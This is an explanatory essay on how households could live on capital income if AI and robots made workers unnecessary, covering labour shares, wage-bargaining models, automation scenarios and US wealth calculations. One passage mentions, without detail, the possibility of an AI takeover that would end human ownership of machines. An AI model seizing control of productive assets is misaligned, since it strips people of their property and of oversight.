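# Living on capital income if production no longer needs workers, and how ownership would have to change

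## Why production that needs workers supports households

Most households in industrial economies live on wages. Employers pay those wages because factories, offices, farms and computers produce little without people to run them. Progress in artificial intelligence and robotics has led economists to ask what would happen under full automation, where machines can do every task in production at a cost that competes with human labor. Output could then be very large while the wages that give most people their share of it shrank or stopped.

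Several proposals would give households an income that does not depend on a job. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. Universal basic capital gives each person their own income-producing capital, usually shares in companies. A social wealth fund owns assets on behalf of a whole population and can pay each resident a citizen dividend. Any of these would have to replace income that households now get from wages, so it helps to know how much wages provide and why employers pay them.

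### Capital, labour and what each earns

Capital is everything productive other than human work, including buildings, machines, computers, robots, software and land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell gives the example of a barber's shop, where the chair and scissors are capital and the barber's time is labour. A share in a company is a claim on capital that entitles the holder to part of any profit the company pays out.

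The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. According to Trammell, the capital share in developed countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent, which leaves 60 to 80 per cent for labour.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) puts the compensation of American employees, meaning wages plus benefits, at 50.9 per cent of gross domestic income in 2025, down from 53.0 per cent in 2021. Gross domestic income is all the income from production inside the country. Only part of the other 49 per cent is profit. Some of it replaces worn-out machines and buildings, some goes to governments as sales taxes and similar charges, and some is the earnings of self-employed people, who supply both the work and the tools.

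An owner who wants to live on capital without depleting it can spend only net capital income, the income left after replacing what has worn out. The nearest official measure, net operating surplus, was 24.6 per cent of gross domestic income in 2022, according to an older release of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2023). This somewhat overstates net capital income because it includes what the self-employed earn by working. Employee compensation was 51.7 per cent that year, more than twice as much.

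*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the US labour share, which adds an estimate for the work of the self-employed, fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. The 50.9 per cent above uses a different definition, so the gap of about eight points between the two figures does not measure a further fall over the six years between them.

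Wages can rise while the labour share falls, because the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker rises from 100 to 130 while the labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, the wage rises from 60 to 65. Autor and Kausik estimate that this has usually happened in the United States, and that the declining share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the technologies that lowered it raised output by more. The 16 per cent figure deserves caution, because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked and so gives a different answer if capital is counted in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The relationship between wages, the labour share and output per worker doesn't depend on that estimate, and it implies that if the labour share is zero, the wage is zero however large output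 becomes.

### What American households live on

In November 2025 American employees received pay and benefits at a rate of $15.9 trillion a year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees, received* (2026). That was about 60 per cent of the $26.5 trillion in the bureau's *Personal Income* (2026), which covers income from labour, land and capital, plus transfers such as Social Security pensions. Interest and dividends were $4.2 trillion, or 16 per cent, according to the bureau's *Personal Income Receipts on Assets* (2026). Transfers were $5.1 trillion in the last quarter of the year, or about 19 per cent, according to its *Personal current transfer receipts* (2026). The small remainder is self-employed earnings and rent, minus the contributions that workers and employers pay into social insurance.

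The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that personal income had reached $27.0 trillion by May 2026, and that wages and salaries, not counting benefits, still made up half of it.

National totals can hide differences between households, because a few very large incomes count as much as millions of small ones. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) divides households into fifths by their income before taxes and means-tested benefits. Labour income makes up most of the average household's income in every fifth, including the richest. The pattern changes only near the very top, where capital income is large enough that the total income of the top 1 per cent rises and falls with it. Means-tested benefits add a lot to the incomes of the poorest households. In 2022, public health insurance for poorer households alone was worth 48 per cent of the bottom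 fifth's other income.

In the Federal Reserve's *Income and Expenses*, a survey report covering 2025, 68 per cent of adults had labour income, their own or a partner's, and 37 per cent had some interest, dividends or rent. Counting people instead of dollars can make capital income seem more important than it is, because the 37 per cent includes anyone with a few dollars of interest on a savings account. Among people aged 60 and over, 44 per cent had labour income and 74 per cent received Social Security.

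Those pensioners' income still depends on the labour market, because payroll taxes on other people's wages finance most of Social Security. Children and partners without jobs depend more directly on somebody's pay. So the 60 per cent understates how much household income would be at risk if employers stopped needing workers.

### Three ways in which the need for workers supports people

The argument that most people's livelihoods depend on capital's need for labour involves three separate mechanisms, which would not all fail at the same time or for the same reason. It often appears as a single claim about power, that owners pay workers because they must.

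One reason is that workers are scarce. Suppose a worker would add 100 to the output of any firm in town. A firm that pays 40 keeps 60, so a rival can profit by offering 50, and another by offering 60. The bidding stops only when the wage gets close to 100, and it raises wages without a union or any threat from workers. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population, landowners had too few workers for their fields, so wages rose even though Parliament passed laws to hold them down.

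Accumulating capital strengthens this effect as long as capital still needs workers. Trammell explains this with hammers: as hammers become more plentiful relative to the hands available to use them, each extra hammer is worth less and each hand is worth more. Each owner who adds capital therefore raises wages and lowers the return on other owners' capital. If the return falls fast enough, owners as a group receive a smaller share of total income even though they own more capital. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when accumulating capital raises labour's share of income, and gross substitutes when it lowers that share.

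Economists dispute which of the two describes the past. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital accumulation has tended to raise the capital share. He could point to mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were gross complements, the capital share should have been higher in those years, but it was lower. Trammell replies that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that nearly all other evidence favours gross complements. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which they would have less reason to do if labour were easy to replace. Knoblach and colleagues (2019) reviewed 2,419 estimates from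 77 studies and found robust support for limited substitution in the US economy.

Autor and Kausik get a similar result from their own data. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital takes the place of labour, at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other countries pooled together. Any value below 1 means that capital and labour are gross complements. The balance of evidence therefore suggests that they have been gross complements up to now, so the long decline in the US labour share probably has causes other than capital accumulation. Economists have proposed causes including new kinds of technology, globalisation, the growth of dominant firms and the weakening of unions.

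Workers can also withhold their work. A strike, a slowdown or a resignation reduces the employer's output, and employers offer workers a better deal to avoid that loss. Bargaining power here means the ability to get a better deal because the other side loses something if you refuse. It matters most where employers do not compete hard for staff, as in a town with one mine, because the bidding described above hardly takes place there.

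Production that needs workers also supports households through the state, because governments have needed working people as taxpayers and soldiers. The Congressional Budget Office reports that federal taxes took 20.6 per cent of American household income in 2022, and that the individual income tax has been the largest of these taxes in most years since 1979. A government that relies on taxes from earnings has a financial reason to pay for schools and public health, even if nobody demands them, because people who can read and are well enough to work earn more.

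States' need for soldiers and taxpayers has also helped people demand a say in government. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, at the end of a war it had fought with conscripts. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote. The timing fits the argument but does not prove it, because campaigners had pressed for both reforms long before. The evidence is mixed on the further claim that states neglect people whose work they do not need.

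### The wage as a bargain

"Bargaining power" is a loose phrase, and a formula makes it easier to see what a machine does to it. Suppose one worker and one firm negotiate over a job. Write:

- y for the output that the job produces,
- o for the worker's fallback, meaning what the worker gets if there is no agreement,
- d for the firm's fallback, meaning what the firm gets if there is no agreement,
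- b for the worker's share of the surplus, a number between 0 and 1.

The surplus is what the two sides gain by agreeing, y − d − o. The worker receives the fallback plus a share of that surplus:

wage = o + b(y − d − o)

This is the standard solution in bargaining theory and goes back to the mathematician John Nash. If y = 100, o = 20 and b = 1/2, and the firm can produce nothing without the worker (d = 0), the surplus is 80 and the wage is 20 + 40 = 60. The firm keeps 40, all of which it would lose if the worker refused.

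Now suppose a machine that can do the same job comes on the market for 70. The firm could buy the machine, sell the output for 100 and keep 30, so d = 30. The surplus from hiring the worker shrinks to 50, and the wage falls to 20 + 25 = 45. The firm keeps the worker and does not buy the machine. The worker produces as much as before but earns a quarter less, because the firm could now use the machine instead.

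If the machine costs 20, the firm's fallback is 80 and the surplus is 100 − 80 − 20 = 0. The wage is therefore 20 whatever b is, and even a union that could claim the entire surplus for its members could not raise the wage. If the machine costs less than 20, the firm buys it, because the firm will not pay any wage that the worker would accept.

There is a simpler way to write the cases with a machine. Call its cost c. The firm's fallback is then y − c, and putting this into the formula gives

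wage = (1 − b)o + bc

The wage no longer depends on output. It is an average of the worker's fallback and the cost of the machine, with b as the weight. Higher productivity therefore doesn't raise wages by itself when a machine can do the job. If the output of the job doubles to 200 and no machine can do it, the wage rises from 60 to 110. With a machine available at 70, the wage stays at 45 and the firm gets the whole increase.

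The formula also shows how collective bargaining raises wages. If a firm can replace any single worker with an outside applicant who costs 25, its fallback d against that worker is 75, the surplus is 5 and the wage is 22.50. If all workers and applicants bargain together, the firm has no replacements, so d returns to 0 and the wage is 60. A union can therefore raise wages a great deal without changing b, by removing the employer's alternative. A cheap machine gives the employer an alternative again, one that a union cannot remove by recruiting more members.

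### When every employer has the machine

So far the worker's fallback has stayed at 20, which is reasonable if only one firm has the machine. But much of that fallback is the chance of a job elsewhere, and if other employers can buy the same machine, their offers fall too.

Suppose a worker who walks away has a one in five chance of finding another job at the going wage, and otherwise lives on 10 from sources other than an employer, such as savings, family or public benefits. When the going wage is 60, the worker's fallback is one fifth of 60 plus four fifths of 10, which is the 20 used above. If the going wage drops, the fallback drops too, which lowers the wage further until the two are consistent.

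| Situation | Worker's fallback (o) | Firm's fallback (d) | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can do the job | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Machine costs 70, one firm has it | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Machine costs 70, all firms have it | 16.7 | 30 | 43.3 |
| Machine costs 20, one firm has it | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Machine costs 20, all firms have it | 11.1 | 80 | 15.6 |
| Machine costs 10, all firms have it | 10 | 90 | 10 |

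The figures are invented, but the direction of the change carries over to real cases. In practice, the chance of finding another job would also fall, which would make matters worse. When only one firm could use the machine, at a cost of 20, the worker could still count on 20, but only because other employers needed people. Once all employers can use it, the wage falls to 10, the income the worker would have without any employer. If the machine becomes cheaper still, employers stop hiring and the worker lives on the 10 alone.

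The three mechanisms fail at different points along this path. The power to withhold work fails first, and it starts to weaken while everyone is still employed. When the machine costs 70, the firm's loss from a refusal to work has already fallen from 40 to 25, and when the machine costs 20, the loss is zero. Employment would look normal for much of this stage, so a designer who waits for mass unemployment before acting will be too late to use the strike as leverage.

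Scarcity lasts longer than bargaining power and does not depend on it. If b is zero, the wage equals the worker's fallback, which competing employers can still push up close to what the worker produces. A person whom one firm has replaced can move to a firm or trade that machines have not reached, and may find that wages there have risen. Most past automation worked out this way for workers in general, though not for every individual, so we can infer little about wages across the economy from the loss of bargaining power in one industry. Scarcity stops supporting wages only when machines can do the job nearly everywhere, because employers then have no reason to bid more than the machine costs. Models of full automation, and the evidence for them, bear on whether that point will come and how near an economy can get to it before wages suffer.

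The state's need for workers fades last and least completely. Part of that need rests on a bargain in which people who could refuse to pay taxes or fight gain rights in return. The bargain weakens as the state finds other revenue and other means of defence. The state also has an interest in schooling future taxpayers, which doesn't depend on a bargain but fades when earnings are no longer worth taxing. Total revenue need not fall. In the example with no machine, a 30 per cent tax on all income takes 18 from the worker and 12 from the firm. With the machine at 70, the tax still raises 30, but 13.50 comes from the worker and 16.50 from the firm. Armies may still need soldiers after offices stop needing clerks, or the other way round. And a legal right to vote or draw a pension does not lapse when its holder stops being useful to an employer, though the holder may have fewer means of defending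 it.

Income from capital depends on none of the three. If the worker in the example received 50 a year from shares instead of the 10, a machine that costs 20 would no longer determine what that household lives on. The worker could turn down any job that pays less than 50 and still receive part of what the machines produce. This is the simplest case for changing ownership. It holds for a whole population only if capital, after replacing what wears out, would yield enough income to replace wages, and if that income would reach households securely every year when neither employers nor governments needed their work.

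## Judging whether capital would stop needing workers

Nobody knows whether or when capital will stop needing workers, but economists have worked out the conditions under which this would happen, and their models show which evidence would count for or against it.

The labour share and the level of wages have to be judged separately, because wages can rise while the labour share falls. Wages could also fall below what a person can live on. A reform has to keep households from falling further and further behind the owners of capital if only the share falls, but if wages fall too, it has to give households enough money for food and rent.

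### How easily capital takes the place of labour

The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms change their mix of capital and labour when the relative price of the two changes. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of using machines. If firms then use 5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20 per cent more, it is about 2.

The dividing line is an elasticity of 1 because income is price times quantity. As owners accumulate machines, the rent each machine earns falls relative to the wage. If the elasticity is above 1, machines per worker increase faster than their relative rent falls, so the owners' share of income rises. If it is below 1, the relative rent falls faster and labour's share rises.

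Economists usually write this as a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = A[aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The exponent r determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − r), so r is negative when the elasticity is below 1 and positive when it is above 1. If firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, then

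capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^r

As capital per worker grows, this ratio shrinks if r is negative and grows without limit if r is positive. The table shows an invented economy that starts with output of 100 per worker and a wage of 60. Capital per worker then grows 10-fold or 100-fold, and nothing else changes.

| Elasticity | Growth in capital per worker | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
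|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 156 | 94% | 146 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 166 | 99% | 164 |
| 2 | 10 times | 348 | 32% | 112 |
| 2 | 100 times | 2,116 | 13% | 276 |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 460 | 13% | 60 |
| Unlimited | 100 times | 4,060 | 1.5% | 60 |

With an elasticity of 2, the wage more than quadruples while the labour share drops from 60 to 13 per cent. An unlimited elasticity means that a fixed amount of capital can do exactly what a worker does. The wage then stays at 60 however rich the economy becomes, and the labour share approaches zero. Wages never fall in the table because only the amount of capital changes. For wages to fall, new technology has to change a or r, or something else that production needs, such as land, has to run short.

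### Why past estimates may not apply

Most estimates put the elasticity below 1, and if it stayed there, accumulating capital would keep raising labour's share of income. But those estimates are for machines that needed people to run them. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that, for this reason, Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

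They also point to the history of growth. If capital had not needed labour, factories could have built more factories without waiting for workers, and each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently. Instead, the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. They answer Piketty's evidence from mid-century Britain and France by citing the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that it disappears after corrections for wear, the changing price of capital goods and housing. With those corrections, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions, as they should if the elasticity is below 1.

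Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on technology ending the shortage of workers. Robots that operate, repair and build other robots stay useful as they multiply, so the share of income that goes to their owners approaches 100 per cent. For this to happen, every product needs a machine-made alternative close enough that customers don't shift their spending to the human-made version as the machine-made one becomes plentiful, but machines don't have to do every job. Trammell and Patel predict a fall in labour's share of income, and add that people might still work under full automation, possibly for very high wages.

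They make no claim about the date, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The combined answers gave a 25 per cent chance that machines could do all human work by 2058, and a median date just after 2100. AI has advanced so much since the survey that these dates are now weak evidence.

### Three stages of automation

A single elasticity for the whole economy hides what AI might change. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate the physical side of production from the thinking that directs it:

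Y = [aK^t + (1 − a)S^t]^(1/t)

S = [vH^w + (1 − v)M^w]^(1/w)

K is physical capital, including computers and robots. S is all the thinking that goes into production. H is the part people do, and M is the part AI does. The numbers a and v are weights. The exponent t is always negative, because equipment and instructions are useless without each other. The exponent w can change sign as AI improves, and the three scenarios differ mainly in its value.

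If AI remains a tool that people must direct, w is negative. AI grows much faster than the human workforce, so human thinking becomes the scarce input. AI's share of income rises at first, then shrinks towards zero, and in the long run workers and the owners of physical capital divide the income.

Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone and others still need people. Suppose every new building needs a design and a site crew, and machines can produce designs for almost nothing. Extra computing power then adds no buildings, because the number of crews limits how many go up. Customers spend a shrinking share of their money on designs and a growing share on crews and their equipment, which economists call the Baumol effect. The long-run labour share is therefore the same as when AI is only a tool, even if machines do 90 per cent of the tasks. However, reaching that share may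 take much longer than when AI is only a tool, possibly longer than a worker's whole career, and AI's owners can collect a large share of income in the meantime.

Under full automation, w is positive and AI can do every essential task. Human thinking no longer limits output, and the labour share tends to zero. Growiec and colleagues conclude that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, because people can copy software almost instantly, which makes hardware the scarce input. That conclusion requires AI to keep growing faster than hardware. If both grow at the same rate in the long run, as Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere, the owners of AI would keep a constant share. Workers' share tends to zero in both cases, but the difference affects which assets a public fund should hold.

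All three scenarios assume that people still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues set aside the possibility of an AI takeover, which would make redistribution policies irrelevant. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel also take continued human ownership and secure property rights for granted. If that objection is right, even a well-designed reform of ownership would be insufficient.

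### What would happen to wages

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. The paper divides work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and hospitality might be supplementary.

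In this model machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. The wage in such a job equals the value of the computing power that the worker saves:

wage = output from one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

If the computing power that could replace an accountant would otherwise produce $30,000 of output a year, the accountant earns $30,000, even if the economy grows a thousandfold. The cost of the machine thus holds down wages across the whole economy, as it did in the single bargain described earlier. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would automate that work too. If AI also does scientific research, each unit of computing power produces more over time, and wages would rise with it by the same formula, though labour's share of income would still tend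 to zero.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they would produce more there than they add to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources efficiently. Individual wages can still fall, because when AI masters the last task that people with a particular skill could do, their wage can drop suddenly to the cost of the computing power that can do the same work.

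Restrepo's figures also suggest how quickly the labour share might fall. He puts the brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all existing computers at about 10^21, which would give eight billion brains between 80,000 and 8 million times the computers' capacity. Growiec and colleagues report that the computing power behind the leading AI models doubles every six months. If the world's total computing capacity grew that fast, it would match the brains' capacity in 8 to 12 years, when the model would cap the labour share at one half. These estimates are very rough, since nobody knows how many operations it takes to reproduce useful human work, but they suggest that the labour share might take years to fall after AI became able to do everything.

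The research group Epoch AI published a much gloomier argument about wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats AI that can do any job as a huge addition to the labour supply. If workers multiply and the things they work with do not, each worker adds less and earns less. Consider a production function with natural resources N:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.35 × N^0.05

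The exponents are illustrative, with 0.05 for natural resources because Trammell and Patel put the resources' share of world income at around 5 per cent. If AI multiplies the effective workforce by 100 while capital (K) and natural resources (N) stay the same, the wage falls by 84 per cent. If K also grows 100 times, the wage falls by only 21 per cent, and a 26 per cent improvement in technology would cancel the loss. So wages would crash suddenly only if AI workers multiplied much faster than factories, railways and power lines. Barnett thinks this could happen but notes that AI would also help build those things and invent better ones.

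The slower decline is harder to avoid. Barnett argues that technology cannot improve forever, because growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, shortages of land and energy push wages down, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages could not stay below subsistence then, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. AI workers need only electricity, so human subsistence would no longer set a floor on wages.

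Barnett gives about a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal guesses, and the model behind them predicts the direction of the change but not its timing. They still deserve some weight in planning, because even a much smaller chance that wages won't buy enough food would justify preparing for it.

Barnett and Restrepo disagree mostly about scarce resources. Restrepo's zone without AI needs land and energy, and it would have to match the prices that AI firms offer for them. Restrepo accepts this but replies that AI would also expand the supply of such resources. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages and scarce resources, including land, would rise. A household that owns land would receive both kinds of income, but a tenant with no assets would receive only the wage.

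### Could people keep some of the work?

Under partial automation, one essential human task is enough to save the labour share. But Restrepo argues that a scarce task becomes more valuable as everything around it grows, until even a very expensive machine is worth using. On this view, a therapist's human touch makes automation more expensive but not impossible. An essential task would therefore continue to protect the labour share only if machines could not do it at any price. The law could create such a task, for instance by requiring a human signature on every medical decision. The resulting income would go to the licence holders, and a legislature could abolish the requirement.

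Customers might also want human work for its own sake. A concert by people is a different product from a concert by robots, even if the two sound identical. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that quite a weak preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is now machine-made goods and L is human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1. But people eventually have all the machine-made goods they want, while human labour stays scarce. If L stays at 1 and K rises from 2 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to labour rises from 12 to 52 to 99 per cent.

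Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Other things will also stay scarce, including natural beaches, patented products and land. Countries and companies compete through weapons, lawsuits and advertising, and each side still wants more after everyone has doubled their spending. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, so a person with a few spare hours may turn down a free ticket to a human concert if machines offer something far more absorbing.

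The strongest reply is that the goods in K change over time. Coca-Cola controls the supply of its original drink, but the drink's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Trammell also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans do spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as the objection requires. The labour share fell anyway, because new technology created more uses for capital. If AI can both invent and make products, that pattern could continue.

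Even so, people may always want some work done by humans, and Trammell concedes that machines may never replace football stars as entertainment. But that would not give everyone an income. The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector pays wages worth less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Restaurants, care and teaching employ far more people, and some customers will prefer a human there too, but how much more they would pay for one is unknown. Demand for human work would support most households only if it were both large and spread across many workers.

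### Would capital keep accumulating?

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to Trammell and Patel that a labour share of zero is a "knife-edge" case. Owners keep adding machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and their own impatience to spend. If a computer chip loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent on top, each new chip must earn 33 per cent a year, however many chips already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share could settle at 60, 70 or 80 per cent. Albrecht considers this an important possibility that Trammell and Patel skipped.

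This is a good reason not to forecast that labour's share will fall to zero. But it is less reassuring for wage earners than it may seem, because a capital share of 80 per cent leaves labour with 20 per cent, about a third of its traditional share. The argument about obsolescence also has a weakness. Chips lose value quickly because next year's chips do more for the same money, so the same savings buy ever more computing power. Albrecht's basic model holds the price of capital goods constant, but Trammell points out in the Forethought essay that capital goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods for decades.

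Albrecht adds that returns might fall because land runs short. That would limit the number of machines, but the income would go to landowners, and land counts as capital here. A shortage of land could therefore stop growth without raising the labour share.

Perfect substitution between capital and labour does not by itself make labour worthless, although Albrecht describes it as another route to zero that holds however much capital exists. In the last two rows of the table above, substitution is perfect and the wage is still 60, because a worker adds as much output as before. The labour share falls only because capital grows. For the wage itself to fall, machines that do the same work must become cheaper relative to what they produce.

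The finding that wages can rise while the labour share falls does not contradict any of these models, since the table shows the same thing. Autor and Kausik also argue that labour shares in all twelve countries they studied are above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise average pay. Like the 16 per cent figure discussed earlier, their estimate depends on the units used to measure capital. In their theory, the labour share that maximises wages is above zero, so for a given amount of capital per worker, pay falls if the share drops below that level. They warn that average wages can rise while wages in some industries fall, and that their result does not apply if the labour share falls because dominant firms raise prices or hold down pay. Their finding is a reason to expect gains from moderate automation. Under full automation, output per worker would have to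 rise tenfold to keep wages level if the labour share fell from 60 to 6 per cent.

### The evidence in late 2026

The best-known measure of what AI can do alone is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

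METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

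These tests cover only part of the economy. A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for many jobs, and the tasks involve no physical work. Models also do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Automation appears to be partial but spreading quickly. Judgement and physical work are the most likely remaining bottlenecks, and nobody has shown that either is permanent.

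American employment figures show little sign of mass replacement. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. It had shrunk by a million over the year. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the share of adults in work at 59.3 per cent. Retirement and lower immigration can shrink a labour force even if AI replaces no one, and AI investment was adding jobs in manufacturing.

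Pay is less reassuring. Hourly wages rose by 3.0 per cent over the year while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year before. A single year of high inflation can cause such a fall, so it does not settle whether capital is coming to need workers less. Low unemployment does not settle it either, because workers' bargaining power can weaken while employment still looks normal.

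### What to measure and which scenario to plan for

Some measurements would separate lasting partial automation from the approach of full automation well before unemployment did.

| Measurement | Some essential work still needs people | Full automation is approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of having machines do a job reliably, compared with the wage | Lower in some occupations, far higher in others | Lower in nearly all occupations |
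| Pay in jobs that machines cannot yet do | Rises and stays high | Drops as machines master one job after another |
| Labour share in making chips, robots and power plants | Stays well above zero | Falls towards zero |
| Return on capital as capital accumulates | Falls | Holds up |
| Labour share without the highest earners | Settles at a substantial level | Keeps falling |

The cost of doing a job by machine is the most direct test, because in Restrepo's model it sets a ceiling on the wage. METR's time horizon measures ability, not cost, so a designer would need both. A falling labour share in the production of capital goods could give an early warning. Few customers care whether a person built the robot that cooks their dinner, so a preference for human work would not protect those jobs. Once machines can make more machines without human help, a shortage of workers would no longer limit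 the growth of capital. Rents and energy prices that rise faster than wages would point towards Barnett's scenario, in which people still have jobs but cannot live on the pay.

Partial automation best describes 2026, but a reform that works only under partial automation would fail when people needed it most. Preparing for full automation by taking capital or income from present owners, however, may discourage investment while wages still depend on it. A proposal should therefore work in a range of cases. Its designer can check what it would pay each household if the labour share fell to 40 per cent while average wages rose, if it fell to 10 per cent while wages did not change, and if wages no longer covered food and rent.

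## Calculating whether capital income could replace wages

National accounts show roughly whether capital could yield enough for everyone to live on, without the need to forecast when or whether machines will take over work. The calculations below use US data and a target income of $50,000 a year for every adult. American employers now pay wages and benefits equal to about $59,000 a year for every adult in the country, employed or not.

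### Dividing today's wealth equally

Suppose capital earns a real return of 4 per cent a year, meaning 4 per cent after inflation and after replacing what has worn out. A person would then need $1.25 million of capital to receive $50,000 a year. The Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026) puts the number of adults at 269.8 million in July 2025, so giving each of them that income would take $337 trillion of capital.

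The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) reports that American households and nonprofit organisations had a net worth (assets minus debts) of $195.9 trillion at the end of June 2026. Divided equally, this would give each adult $726,000, which would yield $29,000 a year at a 4 per cent return. That is 58 per cent of the target and about half of what employers now pay for work. A 5 per cent return would raise the income to $36,300, and a 3 per cent return would lower it to $21,800.

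A return of 4 per cent is consistent with the national accounts. On $195.9 trillion, it comes to $7.8 trillion, or 24 per cent of GDP, close to net operating surplus, which was 24.6 per cent of GDP in 2022. This calculation uses a GDP of about $32.5 trillion, derived from the Federal Reserve's ratio of debt to GDP.

The $29,000 still overstates what people could spend. About $35.8 trillion of the total is equity in owner-occupied homes, which provides shelter instead of cash. Excluding home equity lowers the income to $23,700. Nonprofits' assets should come out too, but they are small. FRED's *Households; Net Worth, Level* (2026) shows that households alone held $175.3 trillion at the end of 2025, about 4 per cent less than the combined figure for that date. Some of the remaining wealth is government bonds. Taxpayers pay the interest on those, so if everyone held an equal amount, people would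 largely be paying themselves.

Share prices also distort the calculation. Net worth rose by $12.8 trillion between March and June 2026, with $10.7 trillion of that coming from higher share prices. At a 4 per cent return, the rise in net worth appears to add $1,900 a year to each adult's income, but companies had few more machines in June than in March. Investors may expect larger profits later, or they may be paying more for the same profits and accepting a lower return, in which case 4 per cent is too high. A designer should therefore base the calculation on the profits that capital earns and be cautious about using its market value.

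Saving more would not close the gap quickly, because the missing $141 trillion is more than four years of the country's output. Adding that much capital would also lower the return on all capital, as long as capital and labour are gross complements. So capital income cannot replace wages in today's economy, even if everyone owns the same amount of capital.

### What changes under full automation

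The shortfall exists because most of the income from production now goes to workers. If machines did all the work and output stayed the same, the money now paid in wages would go to the owners. In an economy that produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, the owners' income before depreciation would rise from 40 to 100. The country would have as much income as before, but the problem would be getting it to people who own little.

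This step assumes that enough machines exist to keep output up, and that they don't wear out so fast that replacing them uses up the saving on wages. Suppose full automation required chips and robots worth one year's output, and they lost 30 per cent of their value each year, as in Albrecht's example of a computer chip. Making up that loss would take 30 of the 60 that used to go to workers. GDP would be unchanged, because it counts output before subtracting wear, but people would have much less to spend.

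The step also assumes that the profits stay in the country. Growiec and colleagues subtract from national income whatever foreign owners of capital and AI receive. A country that rents its AI from American companies could lose its wages while the matching profits went to the United States, where its government could not simply redistribute them. The American calculations are more favourable for that reason and would be a poor guide for most other countries.

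### How much of the return people can spend

A household with wealth W and a real return r starts the next year with

W + rW − spending

A household with wealth W that earns a real return r can spend rW a year and keep its wealth constant in real terms. With $1.25 million at 4 per cent, that is $50,000 a year. But if everyone else's income grows by 2 per cent a year, average incomes double in 35 years, and the household's $50,000 then buys half as large a share of what the economy produces.

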